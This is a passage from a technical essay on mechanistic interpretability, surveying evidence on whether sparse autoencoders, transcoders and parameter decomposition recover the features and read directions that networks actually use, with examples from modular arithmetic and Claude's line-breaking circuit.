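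Anyone who looks at the output weights can find the right direction immediately. Apollo's researchers anticipate this objection with a larger example, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. Every neuron then helps compute many functions, and the important directions are no longer obvious from the weights. A decomposition of the activations might still look interpretable, because its atoms would respond to inputs related to each function.

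### How strong is the argument?

One commenter on the Apollo post pointed out that researchers can test a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. This would expose the unused curve. But an intervention can succeed even with the wrong direction. In the three-neuron example, moving the activations one unit along the leading PCA direction changes the output by 2.4, compared with 3 for the direction that the next layer reads. Another commenter raised the general problem of how to tell a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it.

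Another commenter accepted that SAEs may divide activations up differently from the network but doubted that this matters much. The commenter argued that if a dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle", we know that the network represents red and can find the influence of red by looking at both. Several levels of description can be useful, the commenter added, and the network doesn't compute in words like "red" anyway. Apollo's researchers answered that the same defence would justify studying single neurons, which represent the activations with no error. In their view, working out the features from the later computation was the decomposition's job. The commenter replied that people can at least hope to recognise an SAE's latents as concepts, which is much harder with neurons.

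The commenter seems to be right about a monitor that only has to detect red objects, because either dictionary works. The choice matters more for tracing how the network reaches an answer, since the wrong dictionary doubles the number of connections even in this tiny example.

Another reply was that the activations alone show that colour and shape vary independently, so a better method might separate them without looking at later layers. Apollo's researchers agreed that the structure is visible, but not that the network must therefore use it. They also agreed that their case is "not a knockdown argument". It shows that decomposing activations in isolation can fail, but not how often it fails in real networks. They suggested methods that use gradients, several layers at once or the weights themselves. One commenter showed that gradients solve the x² example, because the gradient of the output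 with respect to the neurons is the read direction, (1, 2, 2), for every input.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

If SAE latents were interpretable only when a network had learned to use them, interpretability would be good evidence for features of the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of several altered versions:

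- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

To score a latent, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it, then use that description to judge whether marked words in other texts actually activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer they tested, while the control was near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. In the smaller models, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken's team that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

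The latents an SAE finds in a random network can't be features the network learned to use, because its weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may come from the text itself. Text is sparse because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and a random network can pass this structure from layer to layer. If x = Dz, where the columns of D are atoms and z is a sparse code, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the atoms but keeps the code. In their toy experiments, random networks with ReLUs sometimes made the data look even sparser. As with Apollo's unused curve, the SAE finds structure that the network didn't learn to use.

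The SAEs found different kinds of latents in the trained and random models. Heap's team measured whether each latent responded to a single token or to many different ones. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, they mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The results are evidence against treating a high average score as a sign that an SAE has found what a trained network has learned. Since the latents differed, Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find it.

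### Modular addition

The best evidence that a computation can favour a basis comes from networks that do arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, which it first memorised. Much later, it learned to answer the rest correctly, a delay known as grokking.

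They found that the network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few values of the frequency k. It places a point at that angle on a circle, using the cosine and sine as coordinates. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score that is close to a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over its chosen frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines at different frequencies partly cancel. The Fourier basis suits this task for the same reason that it suits time-invariant filters, because adding a fixed number modulo 113 is a shift around a circle.

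The scores come from a matrix that reads the 512 neurons. It has 113 rows, one for each answer, and could in principle read 113 independent directions. In fact it reads about ten, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the neurons' activity and measuring the prediction error:

| Part of the activity kept | Prediction error |
|---|---|
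| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give an error of about 4.7. So the ten directions contain all the information used to compute the output, and the other 502 dimensions only add a little noise. The network's embeddings also contained a sixth frequency that the later parts hardly used. A method applied only to the embeddings would have counted it as a feature.

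A single frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons. The 44 neurons with frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency. The network could have mixed all five frequencies in every neuron and separated them at the output, but few neurons, if any, mix all five.

Even here, the computation singles out five planes, one for each frequency, rather than ten particular directions. Within each plane, the score depends only on the angle between two points, one for a + b and one for c, so turning both by the same amount doesn't change it. The choice of cosine and sine axes is therefore a convention. The neurons may not supply axes either. In the two-layer network of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of the 512 neurons has one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency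 have phases spread evenly around the circle.

### Revisions to the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues thought the network combined the two numbers by multiplying cosines and sines to add the angles exactly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm. They found that a similar network with simpler attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions) instead took the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle, and worked out the answer from the midpoint's direction. They called this the Pizza algorithm. Unlike the Clock, it works less well when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then near the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network's scores showed this weakness. When Zhong's team isolated one frequency at a time, the Pizza formula explained about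 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and Pizza networks, which had seemed to use the same circles in different ways, follow versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several together leave only one. They found that neurons in the first layer add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* before the ReLU, whereas Nanda's team had described products of waves. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined models released by Zhong's team in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed a flat disc, with more than 99% of their variance in two dimensions.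 They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

Each of these revisions kept the Fourier basis. Researchers had identified the basis correctly but were wrong about some of the steps, so it is possible to find the right decomposition without fully understanding the computation. The task also doesn't determine the exact dictionary. McCracken and colleagues report that simple networks with one hidden layer learn every available frequency, while networks with more layers or trainable embeddings learn a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

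Training usually leads to single-frequency neurons, but not always. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports them for a generalised form of modular addition. In the equations of *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), the frequencies evolve independently during training, and every neuron that grows ends up with a dominant one. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a neuron trained alone need not develop a dominant frequency. For a set of starting weights with positive probability, training switches the neuron off and leaves its energy spread equally over all frequencies. A single neuron can't solve the task, so this result doesn't conflict with what larger networks do, but it shows that training on modular addition is not enough by itself to produce Fourier features.

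### Multiplication needs a different basis

If networks used ordinary Fourier features for every task, the features might reflect how networks learn rather than what they compute. Modular multiplication is a good test because a different basis suits it. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again, so every non-zero number is a power of 2. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. For example, 4 × 3 is 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, which is 2 modulo 5. If we arrange the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, multiplying by any of them is a shift around the circle, so the basis that suits multiplication is the Fourier basis for that order.

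A feature that is simple in one order can look complicated in the other. The wave (1, 0, −1, 0) has a single frequency. If those are its values at 1, 2, 4 and 3, then listing them in numerical order gives (1, 0, 0, −1), whose energy is split equally between the two non-zero frequencies.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda's team to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks in the ordinary Fourier basis and reported that the networks used all frequencies. Nguyen found the same with the numbers in ordinary order, and no neuron had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency. With the numbers in order of their exponents, 496 of the 512 neurons passed that threshold, and only four frequencies stood out in the embeddings. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of training runs, though the frequencies varied between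 runs. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations and does not include the removal tests that Nanda's team carried out for addition. Still, the architecture and training settings were the same as for addition, so the difference in basis almost certainly comes from the operation the network had to learn.

These networks don't show that a computation can single out an overcomplete dictionary. Ten directions fit into a space of 512 neurons, or into the 128 numbers of the residual stream, so the networks can represent all ten without superposition. Researchers also knew the algebra of the task before they looked, and for multiplication they still missed the sparse structure until someone tried the right order. Next-word prediction has no comparable algebra, so researchers would have to find a language model's basis from its weights and activations.

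## Can one network read the same activations in several bases?

Each of the arithmetic networks had a single task, and one Fourier basis suited the main components that read its activations. A language model has many tasks, so two of its components might read the same activation vector in different bases. The network would then have definite read directions, but no single dictionary would match them.

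### Two readers of one vector

The vector x = (1, 1, 0, 0) is e1 + e2 in the spike code and w1 + w2 in the square-wave code. A reader along e1 needs one connection in the spike code and two in the square-wave code. A second reader, along w2 = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), needs one connection in the square-wave code but two in the spike code, where each spike contributes ½. The two readers together need three connections in either basis, and neither basis lets both of them use a single connection.

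With only two readers, a custom basis solves the problem:

x = (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 0)

The first atom has inner products of 1 with e1 and 0 with w2, and the second has 0 and 1, so each reader has one connection. But suppose later components read all four spikes and all four square waves. A basis for four dimensions can give a single connection to at most four of these eight readers. Counting every non-zero inner product between a reader and an atom gives:

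| Basis | Connections per spike reader | Connections per wave reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Square waves | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| (1,1,0,0), (1,−1,0,0), (0,0,1,1), (0,0,1,−1) | 2 | 2 | 16 |

No basis has fewer than 16 connections, because every atom has non-zero inner products with at least four of the eight readers, by Elad and Bruckstein's uncertainty principle. But no reader is simple in the basis with 16 connections. Choosing a basis by its total number of connections can therefore produce one that suits none of the readers particularly well.

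### Animals and attributes

For a larger, more realistic example, suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and length of tail, span this subspace. Each animal has its own direction, a weighted sum of the attribute directions with typical weights of about 1/√50, or 0.14.

Some circuits (groups of components that work together) read the animal directions, for example to retrieve facts about elephants. Others read the attributes. A circuit that reads furriness might link a furry animal in the room to trouble for people with allergies, and the circuits that read size might also respond to the size of houses and economies.

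Let cᵢ be the strength of animal i, with direction fᵢ, and let aⱼ be the strength of attribute j, with direction gⱼ. A circuit can read each strength, at least approximately, with an inner product. Researchers often go on to assume that all the features, multiplied by their strengths, add up to the activation vector. That is a separate assumption, and it fails here, because each set already adds up to the vector x by itself:

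x = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀

x = a₁g₁ + … + a₅₀g₅₀

Adding the two expansions gives 2x, just as using all eight inner products as weights gave 2s with the spikes and square waves. The circuits perform analysis, and the numbers they extract need not work as weights for synthesis.

We could halve all the weights. The sum is then correct, but the elephant and size atoms each have half the strength that their circuits read. We can easily fix this by making every atom half as long and restoring the weights. The connections are harder to repair. A circuit for elephants would get half its input from the elephant atom and half through the fifty attributes, while a circuit for size would get half from the size atom and the rest from whichever animals are active.

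The table assumes one circuit for each feature and ignores the small overlaps between different animals, which a threshold can suppress.

| Dictionary | Connections per animal circuit | Connections per attribute circuit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 | 50,050 |
| Both, with halved weights | 51 | 1,001 | 101,050 |

A sparse autoencoder would probably learn an atom for each animal, because it can then represent an elephant with one atom instead of fifty. The elephant circuits would be easy to understand, while each attribute circuit would appear as a thousand small connections.

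### Is the elephant a separate concept?

Some interpretability researchers object that this network has no real concept of an elephant. If the elephant direction is only a sum of attributes, the network can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, the attributes are the basic units, and the animals are like the blue squares in the earlier example, which we would rather describe as blue and square.

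The circuits matter more than which units we call "basic". If a circuit stores facts about elephants, describing it in terms of attributes takes fifty connections, whatever we call the units. The network can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two directions overlap by only about 0.14, so circuits can still read both as long as few such features are active at once.

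We could give each animal in the example a label in fifty extra dimensions that no attribute uses. This removes the conflict if the animal circuits read only the labels, because a dictionary of labels and attributes then adds up to x once and gives every circuit one main connection. If the animal circuits read the whole animal direction, attributes included, each of them again needs connections to the fifty attributes.

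Another objection is that if further training taught the network a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, the new circuits might read a slightly different elephant direction from the one the old circuits read. The old and new circuits would then share no single representation of an elephant. However, a separate elephant label could also drift during training. In both cases, a good method should report two related directions instead of merging them.

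The theorems on sparse coding do not guarantee that it can recover all 1,050 features, because they assume sparse codes and the attributes are not sparse. Every animal has some size and some degree of furriness. The sparsest code for an elephant uses only the elephant atom, which gives size a weight of zero even though the size circuits read a large number.

A more flexible method might look for the shortest description of each input, using animals, attributes or both. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". This describes the vector well, but the weights in the description still differ from what the circuits read. If the rabbit direction already contains 0.3 of "cute", a code of 1 for "rabbit" and 0.2 for "cute" means the cuteness circuits read 0.5, not 0.2.

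The example proves that a network can have simple, linearly readable features that don't form a dictionary, but not that language models do. The claim that they do is a guess, based on the large number of circuits in a model and the lack of any obvious reason for them to share a basis. One proposed remedy is to split the weights into circuits first and then find which directions those circuits read.

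### Four descriptions of a character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, and its findings show a milder kind of plurality. The model receives tokens, not characters, and isn't told the width, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the width was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break.

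Gurnee and colleagues described the model's character count in four ways:

| Description | What gives the count | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sparse features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the mechanism |
| A six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation vector falls in the subspace | Intervening on the count |
| A curve in that subspace | The nearest point on the curve | Understanding how the model builds and compares counts |
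| 150 probes, one per count | The probability assigned to each count | Analysing the weights of attention heads |

The features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Usually two features are active at once.

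To find the subspace, Gurnee's team averaged the activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve, a little like a helix. The ten features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near their atoms. The 150 probes are classifiers trained to recognise the individual counts, and they are typically off by about five characters.

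A single read direction predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), but it would have been misleading to say simply that the model stores the count along a line. An accurate linear readout shows only that the count is available along that direction, and the model may use other directions as well.

The interventions support the six-dimensional description. Removing the subspace from an early layer greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In three early layers, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

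### Rotating one curve onto another

The model detects the end of a line using attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation vector by one matrix and an earlier token's by another, then takes the inner product of the two resulting vectors. The larger this inner product is relative to those for other tokens, the more the head copies from the earlier token.

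In certain heads, the two matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A circle shows how this works. Put count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ, and let the head turn the counts by a further angle εθ. The inner product is then

cos((i + ε − k)θ),

which is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. One head can therefore detect an approaching line end at any width. This would be impossible if count and width were single numbers, because the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would give a larger product with a width of 100 than with a width of 50, although the line end is much further away.

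The model uses several such heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined outputs distinguish the two cases. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

To the extent that these heads act as rotations, they single out a subspace but no particular axes within it. Likewise, the filter with equal gains separated two planes without determining a basis for either. The ten features are convenient coordinates for the curve, but the heads' weights don't show that the network needs those particular ten.

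### Ringing

The vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the inner product of their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the ripples that appear beside a sharp peak when some of its frequencies are removed.

Their appendix gives a Fourier explanation, which we can try on eight points around a circle. Suppose we want each point to have an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. The table of these inner products has the same form as a time-invariant filter, so the Fourier basis makes it diagonal. The values on the diagonal are 2, 1.71 (twice), 1 (twice), 0.29 (twice) and 0. If only five dimensions are available, the best approximation keeps the five largest values:

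| Distance around the circle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired inner product | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner product in five dimensions | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

The inner products fall below zero and then rise again. This ringing is a form of the interference that superposition causes, since there are more vectors than dimensions. The Fourier construction also explains how a head can slide the curve along itself, because moving every point one step around the circle is a linear operation that maps the five-dimensional subspace into itself.

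The match with the real model is close but not exact. Fourier components explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, and the Fourier components can't account for how the ranges widen at higher counts.

### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues think that the sparse features may give a true but needlessly complicated description of the computation. They call the extra detail a "complexity tax". With ten features for the count and ten for the width, a head can have up to 100 connections between them, while the geometric description needs one rotation.

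The features were still essential to the discovery. Gurnee's team first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They could draw the curve only once they knew which variable to plot. For the part of the computation that predicts the next word, they had no variable to plot and relied on features throughout.

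It is also unclear how many features a curve should have. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more latents. A larger dictionary might therefore keep dividing the same curve into smaller pieces. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all the atoms by the same angle also gives an equally good dictionary.

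Gurnee and colleagues did not find this problem in the character count. Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, and the researchers call the division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line provides an anchor, which a circle lacks. Some splitting still occurred. Three features covered roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at all line widths, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

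*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms acts as coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, different atoms cover different parts. In dilution, which lies between the two, many atoms overlap and no small group is sufficient. Tests of five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B found dilution. Reconstructions of the curves kept improving until they used many more atoms than the curves had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

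This could also explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different atoms. Several arrangements of atoms can cover the same curve equally well, so each run may learn a different one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms span much the same subspace in every run. We would expect this if the explanation is right, but it could have other causes.

If the atoms belong to a shared shape, researchers can look for the group instead of interpreting each atom separately. In Llama, comparing the atoms' directions didn't reveal the groups. Looking at which latents tended to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked better. This method recovered the shapes for temperature and colour and suggested a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text.

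### Do other models count in the same way?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on models with public weights. Training data seemed to matter more than size. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the larger GPT-2-XL. In the stronger models, three principal components captured 94–98% of the variance in the average vectors, while six were needed for 95% in Claude. The most position-sensitive SAE latents in Llama and Gemma again covered different ranges of counts, but automatically generated descriptions of these latents often failed to capture what they did.

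These results are correlations. In three of the stronger models, the curve completed a turn about every 155 characters, and the test lines were up to 150 characters long, so the period may partly reflect the range of counts in the test.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three leading components at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to make its character counts follow an ideal helix, without giving it the correct line-break positions. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

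But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model barely changed the error, which fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Training towards the helix must therefore have changed something else that later layers use. The helix is part of the mechanism, but a description limited to its three dimensions leaves out much of what produced the improvement.

One mechanism can also serve several tasks, so different tasks do not always use different read directions. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a target length remains. When the model writes a sentence with a set number of words, the heads read the length from the prompt. In prompts with repeated strings of equal length, they read a length the model has inferred. The heads compare positions and lengths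 on aligned curves, as the heads in Claude do.

### Several descriptions or several mechanisms

The line-breaking study describes one mechanism in several ways. The ten features, the curve and the probes all describe the same count, and researchers can choose whichever suits their purpose, as an engineer chooses a basis. In the animal example, the differences are in the network itself, because two groups of circuits read different numbers from the same vector. A description that suits one group makes the other look complicated, whatever the researcher's purpose.

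Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a real example of separate read directions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle on which it represents months. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14.

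The model represents the sum with Fourier features of periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the period of 12 that suits months. Just 28 neurons at layer 18 do most of the adding. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

Each of these neurons has two read directions because it multiplies two inner products, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one direction to read the starting point and the other to read the number to add. In one neuron, for example, one factor depends on whether the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other depends on whether the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

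The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the groups write their results to orthogonal planes. This separation avoids the problem of the animals and attributes. Components that read different orthogonal planes can share one decomposition, because the contributions from those planes add up to the vector without counting any part twice. The circle of months and the decimal sum also don't give one vector two competing descriptions. The circle is clear at the word for the starting month, while the model computes the sum at the end of the question. A circle for the answer also appears at the end of the question, but only several layers after the sum.

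As with the helix, the known planes don't explain everything. Todd and colleagues trained the same model to sharpen its decimal features, and its accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Copying only the sharpened planes into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%.

None of these studies demonstrates a conflict like the one between animals and attributes, but the geometry of the character count would allow one. Its 150 probe directions lie mostly in six dimensions, much as the 1,000 animals lie in fifty. The heads that detect line ends use the curve as a whole. A conflict would arise if some later components responded only to particular ranges of counts while others used the smooth coordinates of the curve. To establish that, researchers would have to find both kinds of component reading the same layer and show that no single set of atoms makes both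 simple.

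## Do methods that use the computation settle on one decomposition?

Researchers studied one circuit at a time to work out how models count characters and add months, which would take far too long for a whole network. Several automatic methods instead build some of the network's computation into their training objective. If the computation favours one decomposition, the decompositions these methods find should agree across random seeds better than those found from activations alone, but so far they mostly don't.

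### Training on effects

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one but a different loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) inserts the reconstructed activations into the model during training and penalises any change in the model's output. It measures the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the earlier example of three neurons that compute x², reconstructing (3, 2, 1) as (5, 1, 1) gives an ordinary SAE a squared error of 5 but adds nothing to an end-to-end SAE's loss, because the next layer still outputs 9.

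This objective does not penalise errors that have no effect on the model's output, but the SAE can still reach the right output by a different route through the later layers. A second version also penalises errors in those layers' activations. It explains the model's performance about as well as the first, and its activations follow paths through the later layers closer to the original ones.

A transcoder converts the input of a single MLP (the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons) into a sparse code and predicts the MLP's output from that code. We can therefore compare its encoder vectors with the directions the neurons read from, and its atoms with the directions they write to.

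In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and its atom both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a latent in the other run. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of these also matched a single neuron. With about a million latents, only 22,000 were shared, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. The layer has 20,480 neurons if we count each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.

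Neurons are the only axes that a layer's nonlinearity makes special, so we might expect a method that imitates the layer to find them. A transcoder's latents that don't resemble neurons seem less closely tied to the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output, with that of the real layer, and found a cosine of about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone gave about the same cosine, while the rest gave only about 0.05. Many of the other latents in these transcoders also stayed close to their random starting directions.

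But the training objective doesn't require neuron directions either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, and reached it faster. So two very different dictionaries can approximate the layer equally well, and the starting point largely determines which one training finds. Latents that don't align with neurons can still be meaningful. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases as units.

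### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the inner product of the activation vector with v and multiplies u by the result, so v is its read direction and u its write direction. The last term, Δ, is the part of the original matrix that the pieces don't account for. There may be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows the decomposition to include mechanisms in superposition.

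Many sums give the same matrix. The matrix that copies two numbers unchanged, for example, is the sum of one piece that copies along (1, 0) and another that copies along (0, 1), but any other pair of orthogonal directions in the plane works as well. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the choice with four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights, with Δ as small as possible.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
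- Removing the pieces an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. A piece with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. Importance depends on the model's final output, so it takes into account how all the later layers use the piece.

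Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a rank-one matrix, so a piece with rank one may still not be simple enough. An extra penalty, proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a piece needed at n positions, favors separating them during training. For example, splitting a piece needed at 500 positions into two needed at 250 each keeps the total number of uses at 500 but lowers the penalty from about 4,480 to 3,990.

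### Why removal has to survive the worst case

The copying matrix shows why the third requirement is so strict. Let d = (1, 1)/√2, and suppose that many inputs point along d. Such an input needs both the piece that copies along (1, 0) and the piece that copies along (0, 1). We could add another piece, ddᵀ, that copies only along d, and set Δ = −ddᵀ to keep the total correct. The input would then need one piece instead of two, just as a blue square needs only one atom when blue squares have their own.

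| What is switched on | Output for input d |
|---|---|
| Only the special piece | d |
| Everything, including Δ | d |
| Everything except Δ | 2d |
| Only the special piece and Δ | 0 |

If we checked only the first two rows, the special piece would look like a real part of the matrix. The other rows show that it isn't, because the supposedly unneeded parts affect the output.

Removing parts at random would partly hide the problem. If we multiply each unneeded part by a random number between 0 and 1, the average output is still d, and the typical error is about 0.4, against a worst case of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use gradient ascent to search for the combination of removals that damages the output most. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

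The requirement also means that if one set of pieces explains the output for one input and another set explains the output for a second, the two sets together should give the right output for both. The special piece would break this, because combining the pieces that explain d with those that explain (1, 0) gives the wrong output for d.

But a search with no limits would be too strict. In superposition, idle mechanisms add small amounts of interference that mostly cancel. If fifty of them contribute 0.01 each and another fifty contribute -0.01 each, the total is zero, but removing only the negative ones leaves 0.5. To prevent the search from undoing this cancellation, Bushnaq and colleagues make it use the same removals for many inputs.

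### Results on a small language model

They applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the unneeded pieces were scaled down at random and to 2.94 when they were removed entirely. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

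The decomposition only partly met the worst-case requirement. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore still ruins the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active elements, VPD gave a lower prediction loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, under all three ways of counting elements. VPD no longer had a clear advantage when they also trained the transcoders on the model's output. For example, one group of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

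But those transcoders had been trained with each layer receiving the model's original activations. When each layer instead received the output of the earlier replacements, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained with the replacements in place failed when each layer received the original activations. They had apparently learned to correct one another's errors, so a low loss didn't mean that each transcoder was imitating its own layer. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the tests.

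VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available pieces rose eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the share of elements in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, at a cosine above 0.5. It was 57% for a transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. VPD's low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because its pieces often have no close match at all in another run.

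### Agreement across seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five seeds. For each element in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity to any element in another run, then averaged these values.

| Elements compared | Trained to match | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | Layer output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Layer outputs | 0.61 |
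| Transcoder latents | Model output | 0.44 |
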